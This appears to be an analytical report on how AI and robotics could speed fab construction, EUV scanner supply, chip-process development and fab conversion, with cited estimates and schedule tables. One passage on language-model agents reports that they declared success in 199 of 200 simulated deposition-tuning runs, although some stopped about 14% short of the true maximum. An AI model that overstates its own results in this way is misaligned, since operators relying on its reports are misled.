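**Where to test tools.** Suppliers can test tools fully before shipping them if the building is late, but if the tools are late, it is better to ship them sooner. In its 2021 results, ASML described a "fast shipment" process that skips some factory tests and leaves final testing to the customer's site. According to eeNews Europe's *ASML sees fast shipments of chip equipment hit results*, this gave customers earlier access to production capacity. The risk is that a fault is found only in the fab, far from the people and parts needed to fix it.

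**Developing the process elsewhere.** Engineers can start learning cycles at an existing fab while crews build the new one, as Terafab's owners plan to do at a research fab near Austin. This could take most of the learning off the critical path. But it requires a second set of tools, and engineers still have to show that the new fab's tools give the same results.

**Building shells in advance.** A company can also build a shell before it needs one. Semiconductor Engineering notes that shells sometimes stand empty during downturns, because tools account for so much of a fab's cost. A government or company expecting an AI boom could deliberately build shells early, which would remove most of the construction from the later lead time. It would have to pay for buildings that might stay empty or not suit the next generation of tools.

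### Gains from AI so far

McKinsey's *Revolutionizing semiconductor fab operations with AI* gives the best-known figure. It estimates that AI scheduling shortened a large North American fab project by two months, or 10%, and cut its cost by 12%. The software found more than 90 possible improvements, such as better use of workers and cranes. McKinsey sells this kind of advice and does not name the project, so the figure is weaker evidence than an independent comparison of similar fabs would be.

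McKinsey also writes that chipmakers take nine to 12 months to review a change to a manufacturing process, and that AI could cut the approval time by up to 20%. That would save up to about two months. Much of the remaining time is probably spent running test wafers.

Buildots' *The Future of Fab Construction* reports a smaller gain. The company sells software that tracks progress on building sites, and it says the software avoided four weeks of delay and 4.3% of rework costs at each Intel fab that used it.

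Academic research provides little evidence about calendar time. In *CONSTRUCTA*, Zhang and Yang (2025) hid entries in a real fab schedule with 4,340 activities and asked a language model to fill them in. With information about related tasks and training on experts' preferences, the system predicted 37.3% of start and finish dates correctly within two guesses, compared with 8.4% for the same model without that help. The test measured how well the system reproduced a human schedule, not whether it could find a shorter one, and the main model was GPT-4o, which is far behind current AI.

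There is even less evidence on tool installation. Exyte's *Tool Install Meeting demands of complex semiconductor projects* describes simulating the installation in 3D to avoid rework on site. Bahadur and da Silva write that vendors and early users of such simulations report faster start-ups. Neither measures how many months the simulations save.

These gains are small compared with the 11-month difference in construction time between Taiwan and the US. This is consistent with today's software improving the plan while people still work at the usual pace.

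### A compressed schedule

The schedule below combines these estimates with the waits from earlier sections to show which assumptions matter. It is an illustration, not a forecast, and describes a leading-edge US fab that opens with a new process. Figures are in months, and the first column also gives today's values.

| Stage | AI does digital work | AI directs human labour | Full automation, today's technology | Full automation, new technology |
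|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design and permits (14 today) | 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Construction (24 today) | 22 | 13 | 6 | 3 |
| Tool installation and qualification (12 today) | 11 | 6.5 | 4 | 2 |
| **Decision to first wafers (50 today)** | **39** | **25.5** | **13** | **8** |
| Six learning cycles (9.5 today) | 9.5 | 9.5 | 4.6 | 3 |
| **Decision to mature yield (59.5 today)** | **48.5** | **35** | **17.6** | **11** |

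"First wafers" means the start of the first trial run. The values rest on these assumptions:

- Design and permits take six months in the first two columns, the shortest time in Exyte's range for Taiwan. The three months under full automation are a guess, which supposes that officials let AI do most of the review.
- Construction takes 10% less time if AI does only digital work, based on McKinsey's estimate. AI-directed crews match Taiwan's 13 months. Robots need six, slightly more than the best case for round-the-clock work.
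- Tool installation today takes the 12 months left over when Exyte's 24 months of construction are subtracted from the 36 that TSMC needed in Arizona. The first two columns shorten it in the same proportion as construction. The third uses the four months that Rapidus needed to set up its first EUV scanner.
- Each learning cycle takes 48 days in the first two columns, the time for priority lots. The third column uses 23 days, which leaves almost no queueing, and the fourth uses Rapidus's target of 15.
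- New technology halves the time for construction and tool installation. No evidence supports this particular figure, and the schedule leaves out the time to invent and test the technology.
- Every tool arrives on the day the building is ready. Money is no obstacle, and reliability tests overlap with other work.
- The learning cycles start only when the fab opens. As in the earlier estimate of six cycles, the schedule leaves out analysis and new masks. It also stops before the fab reaches full output.

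Today's total of 59.5 months is at the low end of C.C. Wei's range of five to seven years. AI that does only digital work cuts this total by less than a fifth. Full automation with today's technology cuts it by about 70%, but the first wafers still take more than a year. Only the schedule in the last column reaches mature yield within a year.

The assumptions that could change these results most are the number of learning cycles and when the tools arrive. Six cycles may be far too few, given Rapidus's experience. But a fab that copies an existing process might need only two, which is about how many ordinary cycles would fit into the six months between TSMC's first trial wafers in Arizona and its first reported success with yield. The tools may also arrive late, since ASML could not keep up with demand from AI in October 2026, according to Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t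 keep up with AI* (2026).

The next table gives the months from decision to mature yield, rounded to whole months. Delivery dates count from the decision to build.

| Change to the schedule | AI does digital work | AI directs human labour | Full automation, today's technology | Full automation, new technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49 | 35 | 18 | 11 |
| Two learning cycles | 42 | 29 | 15 | 9 |
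| Twelve learning cycles | 58 | 45 | 22 | 14 |
| Tools arrive in month 12 | 49 | 35 | 21 | 17 |
| Tools arrive in month 24 | 49 | 40 | 33 | 29 |
| Twelve cycles, and tools in month 24 | 58 | 50 | 37 | 32 |

Late tools make no difference in the first column, because the building isn't ready until month 28. Under full automation with today's technology, the building is ready in month 9. If the tools arrive in month 24, it stands empty for 15 months, so the fab would not reach mature yield any sooner even if robots could put up the building in a week.

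## The supply of chipmaking machines

If a fab takes six months to build but its tools take eighteen months to arrive, it will stand empty for a year. Delivery times depend on how many other companies have ordered the same tools and how fast toolmakers can expand production. A shortage of any essential tool can delay a whole fab. The EUV scanner is the clearest example, because every leading-edge chipmaker now depends on ASML for it.

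Cleanrooms, rather than chipmaking machines, were the biggest bottleneck for 2026 and 2027, the chip researcher Dylan Patel said in remarks that Longport reposted. Chipmakers without space for new scanners were upgrading their old ones. In his interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Dylan Patel said he expected scanners to become the tightest limit on AI by 2028 or 2029, after packaging and then electric power had held it back in earlier years.

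The change may come sooner. In October 2026 ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said planned output for 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026). Some customers were already asking about orders for 2029 and 2030. If AI and robots finished buildings faster, more fabs would compete for the same limited supply of scanners.

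### Queues and build times

A buyer of a chipmaking machine waits while earlier orders take all of the maker's output (the queue), and then while the maker produces the machine (the build time).

By July 2026 ASML had orders for nearly all the EUV scanners it planned to make in 2027, according to Benzinga's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). A chipmaker that ordered one that month could expect to wait at least 17 months, until 2028. According to informal industry estimates, a scanner takes only four to five months to assemble and usually ships 12 to 18 months after it is ordered.

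If AI cut assembly from five months to two but ASML received no more mirrors than before, ASML would finish each scanner sooner and then wait for the next set of mirrors. It would ship the same number of scanners a year, so the queue would hardly shorten. Doubling output would halve the queue, even if each scanner took as long to build as it does now.

Assembling each machine faster raises output if factory space is the limit. By Little's law, a company that ships 65 machines a year and takes 4.5 months to assemble each one has about 24 in assembly at any time (65 × 4.5 ÷ 12). To ship 110 a year with the same number in assembly, it would have to cut assembly time to 2.7 months.

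To use its space better, ASML is already shortening its production cycle and moving prototypes and research machines out of the cabins, the clean bays where crews assemble scanners. Roger Dassen, its chief financial officer, described these changes in the call transcribed in StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). Fouquet said they could raise output to 110 a year without new cleanrooms.

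### Inside an EUV scanner

EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and both air and glass absorb it, so the machine has to keep the light in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. A laser produces the light by turning tiny drops of molten tin into a hot plasma. Mirrors direct the light onto the mask and then onto the wafer, while the mask and wafer move in opposite directions on fast stages. According to Patel, each new layer has to line up with the one below to within about three nanometres.

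| Part | What it does | Maker |
|---|---|---|
| Drive laser | Heats the tin drops | Trumpf, Germany |
| Light source | Supplies the drops and collects the light | Cymer, an ASML company in San Diego |
| Mirrors | Carry the light to the mask and the wafer | Zeiss, Germany |
| Mask stage | Moves the mask | ASML, in Connecticut |
| Wafer stage | Moves the wafer | ASML, in Europe |

ASML has no other supplier for Trumpf's lasers or Zeiss's mirrors. The mirrors are probably the hardest part to make in larger numbers. Zeiss has to polish each one to an almost perfect shape and coat it with many extremely thin layers, and one flaw can make it useless. Patel recalls that a scanner has about 18 mirrors, so making 65 scanners a year would take nearly 1,200 mirrors. That is too few for ordinary mass production, and he calls the work "quite artisanal". There are few reliable public figures for how long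 a set takes to make.

ASML assembles and tests each scanner in the Netherlands, then takes it apart, flies it to the customer in several planes and reassembles it. At Rapidus, the first test exposure came about four months after delivery. These months count towards the fab's schedule even when there is no queue for scanners.

### How many fabs a year's scanners can equip

ASML (2026) said it could build around 65 standard (low-NA) EUV scanners in 2026. It planned to raise that capacity by 30% for 2027, to about 85, and was looking into another 30% for 2028, to about 110. High-NA scanners, a newer type that prints finer detail, add only four or five machines in 2026.

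ASML (2025) reported 67 new lithography machines of all kinds in the second quarter of 2025 and 66 in the third. These counts are probably the source of the figure of 65 EUV scanners a quarter that circulates online, which would mean an implausible 260 a year.

Patel's figures make it possible to estimate how many scanners a fab needs. He says a 3 nm wafer has about 70 patterned layers, of which EUV scanners print 20. One scanner processes about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so in a year it can make

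75 × 0.9 × 8,760 ≈ 590,000 passes

where one pass prints one layer on one wafer. A large fab that starts 50,000 wafers a month needs

50,000 × 12 × 20 = 12 million passes a year

It therefore needs about 20 EUV scanners. At Patel's price of $300–400 million each, they would cost $6–8 billion.

Memory makers also use scanners, so logic fabs, which make processors, cannot have all of them. Memory accounted for 49% of ASML's machine sales in the second quarter of 2026, according to Benzinga. That share covers every type of machine, but the split is similar in Patel's figures for AI hardware, where 3 nm processors account for 1.1 million of the 2 million scanner passes needed to make the chips for each gigawatt of data-centre capacity.

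| Year | EUV scanners | Large logic fabs equipped if all scanners go to logic | If half do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 65 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 2027 (planned) | 85 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| 2028 (under study) | 110 | 5.4 | 2.7 |

Scanner speed is the least certain input. ASML specifies speeds far above the 75 wafers an hour used here, partly because it assumes a smaller dose of light than many production layers need. At 150 wafers an hour, a fab would need only ten scanners, and every figure in the last two columns would double.

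If the industry started twice as many fabs a year, it would need 130 scanners a year instead of 65. If ASML kept raising output by 30% a year, it would pass that level in 2029. If fab starts doubled every year, as in the ten-fab example, scanner output would have to rise from 65 a year to 520 a year in three years.

The total stock of scanners would grow more slowly than ASML's annual output. Patel estimated in March 2026 that chipmakers had 250 to 300 scanners. Adding ASML's planned output to the middle of that range gives about 340 at the end of 2026, 425 at the end of 2027 and 535 at the end of 2028. The stock would therefore grow by about 25% a year, the rate Davidson guessed for the number of chips. Doubling the stock during 2027, to match the one-year doubling time in Binder's automated economy, would take 340 new scanners, four times what ASML plans to make that year.

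These limits have already moved without superhuman AI. Patel said in March that even very aggressive expansion would raise output to only a little over 100 machines a year by the end of the decade. In July ASML was looking into making 110 in 2028, and in October it was looking for ways to exceed that.

### What AI could change

Better demand forecasts might bring the quickest gains. Immersion scanners are older machines that print many of the layers EUV does not. In 2025 ASML told Zeiss to prepare for far fewer of them than customers turned out to want. Output was low in the first half of 2026, and ASML expected to catch up only in the second half. The mistake delayed scanners by months even though the factories to make them already existed.

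Patel also thinks many suppliers underestimate demand for AI and build less than their customers ask for. If four companies in a chain each planned for 90% of what the next one wanted, the last would plan for only 66% of the original demand. A superhuman forecaster could help only if suppliers trusted its forecasts, and they have reasons to be cautious. For example, ASML once wanted capacity for 90 EUV scanners a year by 2025, according to SemiAnalysis' *ASML & The Semiconductor Market In 2025 & 2030*. A supplier that built for 90 would still have had spare capacity in 2026.

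Money is less of an obstacle. Patel puts the cost of a gigawatt of AI data centres at about $50 billion, while the three and a half scanners needed to make its chips cost about $1.2 billion. Even if scanners cost ten times as much, the total would rise by about a fifth. Buyers could therefore pay suppliers to build factories early and promise to cover their losses if demand fell.

**Better yield of optics.** As an illustration, if 80% of mirrors passed inspection and AI helped raise that to 95%, Zeiss could deliver about 19% more mirrors without starting any more. The gain would be smaller if Zeiss can already repair most of the mirrors that fail.

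Scanners that run 90% of the time have little room for improvement. Raising their uptime to 98% through faster repairs and better fault prediction would add 9% to the output of every scanner already in use.

Faster machines could add more output than better repairs. Dassen said ASML's 30% increase in machines for 2027 would provide about 45% more wafer capacity, because the newer models are faster. MarketBeat's *ASML Q1 2026 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) lists a specified speed of 260 wafers an hour for the next model and about 330 by 2031, made possible by a stronger light source. The fastest configuration in 2026 processes 230 an hour, so 330 would be a 43% gain. Combined with 98% uptime, it would raise output per scanner by 56%.

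Chipmakers can get some of this extra speed by upgrading scanners they already own. In an interview released by ASML (2026), Dassen said many upgrades are largely software and take little machine time. AI might quickly find more such upgrades. A stronger light source is harder, because engineers have to build it and the mirrors have to withstand the extra heat.

**Second sources.** A rival supplier of mirrors or lasers would remove a single point of failure, but it would first have to learn skills that Zeiss and Trumpf developed over many years. AI could help with the design and guide the workers, but the rival would still need to make trial parts, and ASML would have to test them in complete scanners. Establishing a second maker of whole scanners would take longer. Patel thinks China may have some EUV machines by the end of the decade. A way of printing fine layers without EUV would avoid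 the problem, but it would need its own machines.

### Delays that stack

ASML can increase scanner production fairly quickly while its suppliers have spare capacity. Dassen said the current expansion relies on earlier investment by ASML and its suppliers in the parts that take longest to make. Growth of 30% a year will probably be harder once the spare capacity is used up.

After that, making more scanners requires more factories for optics, lasers and other parts. Those factories need polishing machines, coating chambers and measuring instruments, which also take time to make. The example below follows the mirrors. The four months for setup come from Rapidus, the five months for assembly come from the informal estimates above, and the other durations are assumptions.

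| Stage | Months with spare mirror capacity | Months if Zeiss needs a new factory |
|---|---|---|
| Build and equip the mirror factory | – | 24 |
| Make the first set of mirrors | 12 | 12 |
| Assemble and test the scanner | 5 | 5 |
| Ship it and set it up in the fab | 4 | 4 |
| **Total** | **21** | **45** |

If the makers of polishing machines also had to expand first, delaying the mirror factory by a year, the total would rise to 57 months. Halving ASML's assembly time would shorten that by only two and a half months.

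Coordination can prevent some of this stacking. Suppose three companies in a chain each need 18 months to expand. The chain takes 54 months if each waits for its customer to finish expanding, but only 18 if all three start at once. ASML already does some of this. Dassen said it was preparing for 110 scanners in 2028 before it had orders for them all. But one supplier that starts late can delay the rest, and Patel estimates that ASML's chain has more than ten thousand, including suppliers of suppliers.

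Robots could also build the suppliers' factories and do much of the work inside them. If full automation with today's technology shortened every stage in the right-hand column by about 70%, as it did the compressed fab schedule, the first additional scanners would reach the fab in month 12. That is three months after the building would be ready, so the fab would reach mature yield in month 21 instead of month 18. If the polishing machines caused the extra year's delay and automation cut that by 70% too, the scanners would arrive in month 16. There is no direct evidence that Zeiss could make mirrors 70% faster, and a new factory's first few sets of mirrors would supply scanners for only part of one large fab.

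## How far AI could speed up the development of new chip processes

A new fab can copy a process that already works in another fab, or start with a new one. Engineers copy a process by installing the same models of tool, loading the known settings and adjusting them until the wafers match the originals. To invent one, they first have to find out which transistor, materials and settings will work. TSMC copied a 4 nm process at its first Arizona fab and had good yields about six months after the first trial wafers. The company's 2 nm process took about six years from the start of research to volume production.

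Slow process development would limit how quickly the chips from new fabs improved. AI and robots could still build more fabs, because every new fab could use an existing process.

### How a chipmaker develops a node

| Stage | What engineers do | TSMC's 2 nm node |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory research | Study structures and materials that might be useful one day | More than 15 years of work on nanosheets by 2022 |
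| Pathfinding | Choose the transistor structure and main materials | 2019–2020 |
| Process steps and integration | Develop each step, join the steps into a full process and run test chips | From 2020 or 2021 |
| Yield and reliability | Raise yield, run aging tests and make customers' first designs | 2024–2025 |
| Transfer to production | Hand the process to a high-volume fab and match the results there | Volume production from late 2025 |

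Nanosheets are thin ribbons of silicon inside a transistor. The gate, which switches the current, surrounds them. C.C. Wei said TSMC had worked on nanosheets for more than 15 years when it chose them for the 2 nm node (TSMC, 2022).

TSMC launched its 2 nm project in 2019, expecting development to take four years and production to start by 2024, according to SemiMedia's *TSMC announces the launch of 2nm process development* (2019). TSMC's annual report for 2020 dates the start of development to 2020, while its *2021 Business Overview* dates both the start and the first pilot wafers to 2021. TSMC received the first finished customer design in 2024, when it was still working on yield and reliability. Volume production began in the fourth quarter of 2025, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC officially begins 2nm chip volume production in Q4 2025* (2025). That met the target TSMC gave in 2022 but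 was about a year later than it had expected in 2019.

Intel took about as long to develop RibbonFET, its version of the same transistor. Intel's *Device Engineering* counts almost seven years from the start of pathfinding in 2018 to the start of risk production, the limited early output that comes before full volume. Chung-Hsun Lin, who led the work, says yield, performance and reliability "always hurt each other", because improving one can make the other two worse. Intel was also moving the power wiring to the back of the wafer. It first tested the new wiring with its older transistors, so engineers could tell which of the two changes had caused a fault.

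A working chip in a laboratory is still years away from production. IBM unveiled a 2 nm chip in 2021, more than four years before TSMC began producing 2 nm chips in volume. In March 2026, IBM and Lam Research, an American toolmaker, began a five-year programme to develop materials and processes for nodes below 1 nm (IBM 2026).

Chipmakers keep much of this delay from slowing the release of new nodes by developing several at once. In 2019 TSMC was starting trial production at 5 nm, developing 3 nm and starting work on 2 nm. This overlap lets it introduce a new node every two and a half to three years, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to Initiate 1.4nm Process Technology R&D*, although each takes about twice as long to develop. The next, A14, is due in 2028, Focus Taiwan reports.

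Customers also limit how much engineers can change a process late in development. They start designing chips for the process years before it is ready, using the chipmaker's projections of how its transistors will behave. If AI found a better transistor in the final year, customers might have to redo their designs to use it.

### Engineers against algorithms

The best-known experiment on AI and process development covers one of the hundreds of steps in making a chip. In *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023), engineers and algorithms competed to tune a simulated plasma etch, in which electrically charged gas cuts a deep, narrow hole into silicon dioxide. All the researchers worked at Lam, which sells etching machines.

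Each player chose a recipe, a combination of 11 settings such as pressure, power, gas flows and temperature. The simulator then returned a picture of the hole and six measurements. To meet the target, all six had to fall within set limits. Each recipe cost an imaginary $1,000, plus another $1,000 per batch, and the player who met the target at the lowest cost won. Only 0.003% of random recipes met it, so a random search would have needed about 33,000 tries.

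Six engineers with doctorates took part, three of them with more than seven years' experience. The best reached the target for $105,000. The algorithms used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next experiment. Kanarik and colleagues ran three versions 100 times each, and only 13 of the 300 attempts beat the best engineer. They let one of the other attempts continue, and it reached the target at a cost of $739,000.

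The engineers did better early on because they knew roughly what each setting does to a plasma. The algorithms lacked this knowledge at first, so they wasted experiments on settings that had no real chance of working. Restricting the search to the ranges the best engineer thought worthwhile was enough alone to make random recipes succeed 90 times as often.

The engineers slowed down near the target. In 95% of their recipes they changed only one or two settings at a time, which makes the results easy to interpret but works badly when fixing one measurement spoils another. The algorithms changed many settings at once. When the best engineer did the early work and the best algorithm took over at the right point, the median cost fell to $52,000. The cost was higher if the algorithm took over too early, because it had trouble finding the target, or too late, because the engineer's slow progress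 added to the bill.

Halving the cost does not halve the time, because the algorithms ran one recipe per batch and so needed more batches, one after another, for the same money. At the engineers' average of four recipes per batch, the winner's $105,000 would have paid for 84 recipes in 21 batches. A company in a hurry would test many more recipes in each batch, since $1,000 per recipe is trivial compared with the cost of a late fab.

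The result is also relevant to copying a process to another tool, which mostly requires fine tuning. Kanarik and colleagues expect that algorithms might do well at fine tuning from the start.

### Language models and learned simulators

The algorithms in Lam's experiment lost early because they included no knowledge of physics or chemistry. Researchers have since tried to add that knowledge by training algorithms on simulated data or by using language models.

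In *Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond*, Gu, Ying and colleagues (2025) trained one neural network to simulate an etching machine and another to generate a recipe for a desired hole. After training on the simulation, the second network met Lam's six targets in five rounds on the machine. Gu and colleagues compare this with at least 20 rounds for Lam's combined method and 84 for a senior engineer.

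The comparison makes the new method look better than it is. The machine was simulated, the rivals' figures came from Lam's paper rather than a new side-by-side test, and the count of five rounds excludes the data used to train the imitation. The engineer's figure of 84 probably counts recipes, which would have taken only about 21 rounds. The result is still good evidence that prior data can replace many experiments when the new target resembles old ones.

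Language models can start without such data. Yanguas-Gil (2026), in *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models*, tested agents built on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, which stronger models have since overtaken. The agents had to tune atomic layer deposition, which grows a film by exposing a surface to two gases in turn, on a simulated reactor. Growth per cycle stops rising once each exposure is long enough to fill the surface, and the agents had to find exposures just long enough to reach that point.

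The agents judged their own success, and reported it in 199 of 200 runs, after an average of two to eight rounds depending on the process. When GPT-5 agents began one slow process with exposures that were far too short, they stopped at growth that averaged 14% below the true maximum. In a fab, where hundreds of later steps depend on each film, an agent that stops too soon could cause more trouble than one that reports failure.

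*Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* describes a 2026 experiment in which an AI agent wrote recipes for a real machine that builds mirrors from alternating thin layers. Each pair of layers had to be 6.85 nanometres thick, within 3%. The agent's first recipe was off by about 20% on two specimens. After the agent corrected the recipe using measurements of those specimens, the error fell to 2.3%, and a second correction reduced it to 0.8%. The language model cost $42.28 to run. Before these runs, two attempts had failed to start the plasma and one complete run had coated an empty holder.

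Language models do not necessarily replace the older algorithms. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) found that language models search greedily, heading for the nearest promising solution. On physical problems where the best solution is isolated, all three models tested did worse than a conventional optimiser. This suggests dividing the work as in Lam's experiment, with a language model in place of the engineer.

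*Real-to-Sim Calibration of Bosch Etching Simulators with Few-Shot XSEM Data* (2026) describes a system of this kind, which fits an etching simulator to a few microscope images of real wafers. A language model proposes adjustments at first, and a statistical model contributes more once it has enough results to be reliable.

Automated laboratories also run the experiments. In one, an optimiser adjusted four settings to grow better films of gallium oxide, a material for power electronics. *Interpretable self-driving sputtering epitaxy reveals human-usable growth rules for β-Ga2O3 films* reports that a person who followed a rule drawn from its results nearly matched its best film after 58 runs. Part of the lasting benefit was therefore a rule that people could use without the machine.

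AI can also speed up the calculations used to design masks. Light spreads as it passes through a mask, so software has to distort the mask's pattern so that it prints correctly. *VPEvolve* (2026) describes a language-model agent that writes recipes for these corrections. Computing the corrections is entirely digital, so more computing power can shorten it, but a machine still has to write the finished mask.

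### From a new compound to a chip

AI can screen huge numbers of possible compounds and predict which are stable, meaning they will not break down into other substances. But before a fab can use a material, engineers must also be able to deposit it evenly across a wafer without overheating the layers below, etch it cleanly, keep it from contaminating other tools, and show that it will last for years.

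Hafnium oxide shows how long it can take to bring a new material into production. Transistors used to have a thin layer of silicon dioxide between the gate and the silicon beneath it. By the early 2000s this layer was about 1.2 nanometres thick, and current leaked through it. A layer of hafnium oxide can be about five times as thick and have the same electrical effect, so much less current leaks through. Researchers were studying it for this purpose by the late 1990s. Intel announced working transistors that used it in 2003 and began volume production in 2007.

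After choosing hafnium oxide, Intel still had to make it work in transistors. With the silicon gates then in use, the new transistors needed too high a voltage to switch, and electrons moved through them too slowly. Intel had to replace the gates with metal ones, using different metals for the two types of transistor on a chip, and change the order of the manufacturing steps to protect the metals from heat. A database of stable compounds would have included hafnium oxide, but Intel could not have learned about these problems from it.

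The requirements of mass production can even affect the choice of molecule for the resist that EUV scanners print on. *Mechanisms of Film-Formation-Related Defects in EUV Photoresists for Sub-3 nm Nodes* recommends designing the molecule with production limits in mind, including how viscous the liquid is and how fast its solvent evaporates. Otherwise a resist might work on a flat test wafer and fail on the uneven surface of a real one.

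AI could help most by letting researchers test more materials at the same time. Suppose qualifying a material takes four years and one candidate in four succeeds. Testing candidates one after another would take 16 years on average to find one that works. Testing ten at once would give a 94% chance of at least one success within four years, if the candidates fail for unrelated reasons. This would require more tools and more laboratory staff or robots, but not shorter tests.

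### What simulation can replace

If engineers could simulate a whole process accurately enough, they would need very few trial wafers. Software can already simulate some of the physics well enough, including how light passes through a mask, how current flows through a transistor of known shape, and many properties of a pure crystal. Lam's simulator took less than ten minutes to etch a virtual hole.

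Etching and deposition are harder because the result depends on the particular machine. Gas particles react with the wafer, with each other and with the chamber walls, and nobody has measured the rates of all these reactions. Lam's simulator matched real etching only qualitatively, after its makers adjusted it to existing data. The paper *EPreNet* cites an earlier neural network whose predictions of one etching error were off by just under 15% on average.

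Kanarik and colleagues think that engineers will always need new data near the target, where small interactions between settings start to matter. This is convincing for a new node, which uses conditions that nobody has tried, but less so for a process that hundreds of tools already run, because records from those tools could train a much better model.

Even a model that predicts the average hole perfectly might not predict yield, because tiny failure rates compound across a chip's contacts just as they do across process steps. If a chip has ten billion electrical contacts, most chips will work at a failure rate of one contact in 100 billion, but most will fail at a rate of one in ten billion. Engineers cannot see that difference in a few microscope images, and to predict yield, a simulation would have to model extremely rare failures accurately.

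Some faults come from causes outside the model, such as a worn seal that occasionally sheds particles. If such a fault spoils one wafer in 1,000, a trial of 100 wafers has a 10% chance of including a spoiled one. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 3,000 wafers. A pilot line that starts 25 wafers a day needs four months to start that many, while a fab that starts 50,000 a month needs less than two days. Engineers therefore find many rare faults only when volume production begins.

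Better models could still make many runs unnecessary by ruling out recipes that are bound to fail, choosing experiments that distinguish between possible causes, and predicting how a change in one step will affect later ones. The single-step experiments suggest savings of half or more. Nobody has published a comparable measurement for a complete leading-edge process, so applying that figure to one is a guess.

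### Counting the sequential runs

The time that development takes can be written as

T = N × (R + A)

where N is the number of runs that must follow one another, R is the time that each run takes, and A is the time to analyse the results and decide what to change. If AI reduces A to zero and changes nothing else, development becomes 1 + A ÷ R times as fast. For a tenfold speedup, analysis would have to take nine times as long as the runs do now.

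Suppose each round consists of a full run of 48 days, as for the priority lots in the earlier example of learning cycles, followed by 24 days of analysis. About 20 rounds would fit into the four years or more between TSMC's first 2 nm pilot wafers and volume production. The 24 days and the 20 rounds are assumptions chosen to match that period.

| Change | Runs | Days per run | Days of analysis | Total |
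|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 48 | 24 | 47 months |
| Instant analysis | 20 | 48 | 0 | 32 months |
| Half as many runs | 10 | 48 | 24 | 24 months |
| Half as many runs, instant analysis | 10 | 48 | 0 | 16 months |
| The same, with almost no queueing | 10 | 23 | 0 | 8 months |

Instant analysis saves a third of the time, and halving the number of runs would save more. Better analysis can also reduce the number of runs needed by extracting more information from each one.

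Faster analysis speeds up the tuning of a single step much more than the development of a complete process, where each run takes weeks. If a single-step test takes one day and people spend four days discussing the results, instant analysis would make the work five times as fast. Results from single-step experiments can therefore make AI look more useful than it would be for a complete process.

Shorter development would also let chipmakers introduce nodes more often. A company that spends six years on each node and launches a new one every three years has two in development at a time. If AI halved the development time and the company still worked on two at once, it could launch a new node every 18 months, provided customers could redesign their chips that quickly.

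A company building a fab with full automation would have to decide whether to wait for a new process. In the compressed schedule with today's technology, the fab starts its first wafers in month 13. If engineers began pilot runs elsewhere on the day the company decided to build, with 23-day runs and instant analysis, a process that needed ten runs would be ready in month 8. A process that needed 20 runs would not be ready until month 15, so the company could start wafers sooner by copying a process it already had.

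## Converting existing fabs instead of building new ones

A company that copies one of its existing processes may also be able to reuse a fab. It can get more wafers from tools that are already running, switch a production line to other chips, or install tools in an existing building. Each option skips some stages of building a new fab.

| Option | Stages it skips | Example | Time to output |
|---|---|---|---|
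| Raise output from installed tools | All construction and nearly all tool installation | TSMC's 3 nm lines | Gradual gains, with no single date |
| Switch a line to another product or node | Site, structure, cleanroom and much of the tool installation | Phone chips to AI chips on the same node | About 6 months (calculated) |
| Fit out an empty shell | Site, most permits and structure | TSMC's second Arizona fab | At least 18 months from finished building to volume output (planned) |
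| Rebuild an old fab | Site and structure, sometimes the cleanroom | Micron's purchase of a fab in Taiwan | 18–23 months from agreement to substantial output (planned) |

The times for the last two options overlap because Micron bought a fab with a ready cleanroom. A building that needed a new cleanroom or a stronger floor would take longer.

### Installed tools and line switches

*The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) forecast that TSMC's 3 nm lines would run at more than 100% of their nominal capacity in the second half of 2026, and reported that TSMC was moving some process layers to other fabs to free up room. TSMC is also adding 3 nm capacity by converting 5 nm tools.

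The results show up in TSMC's revenue. Its quarterly figures imply that sales of 3 nm wafers rose by roughly 70% between the first and third quarters of 2026, while sales of 5 nm wafers barely changed. None of the additional 3 nm fabs that TSMC announced in April had opened by then. Part of the increase may have come from price rises and new tools in existing buildings rather than from conversion.

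Switching a line to a different chip can require only a new set of masks. A 3 nm line that makes phone processors can make AI processors with the same tools if someone has already designed the AI chip for that process. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes that a finished chip ships ten weeks after its wafer is completed. If the wafer takes 120 days, the first AI chips would ship about six months after the switch.

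The work needed to move a line to another node depends on the two nodes. TSMC's 5 nm and 3 nm processes both use FinFETs, transistors in which the gate wraps around an upright fin of silicon. According to Tom's Hardware, 3 nm is the last TSMC node to use them. Converting a line from 3 nm to 2 nm would probably require more new tools than converting one from 5 nm to 3 nm, because the 2 nm process uses nanosheet transistors instead.

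Memory makers are switching lines too. Samsung makes DRAM, the working memory in computers and AI chips, and NAND flash, which stores files. DIGITIMES reports that in November 2025 Samsung was considering cutting NAND output on lines that make both. By March 2026, Samsung was aiming to make more than 200,000 wafers a month of 1c DRAM, its newest type, by the end of the year, according to a press report posted on SemiWiki (2026). That deadline is about 13 months after Samsung was considering the NAND cut, although part of the increase would come from added equipment.

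SK hynix planned to start mass-producing 1c DRAM in 2025. TrendForce reports that the company expected 1c to make up more than half of its general-purpose DRAM output in South Korea by the end of 2026.

### Empty shells and used fabs

Starting with an empty shell saves less time than expected, because installing and qualifying the tools takes so long. TSMC's second Arizona fab will take at least 18 months to go from a finished building to volume output. Samsung, which had stopped work on its P5 memory fab in Pyeongtaek for two years during a downturn, expected to finish the building in the first half of 2027 and begin mass production in late 2028.

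One TSMC project may show the value of an early start. 张 reports that in October 2026 Wei announced another 3 nm fab in Tainan, with volume production planned for the first half of 2028. That is 15 to 20 months after the announcement, less than the two to three years Wei says it takes to build a fab. TSMC had probably prepared the site, or even begun the building, before it announced the project.

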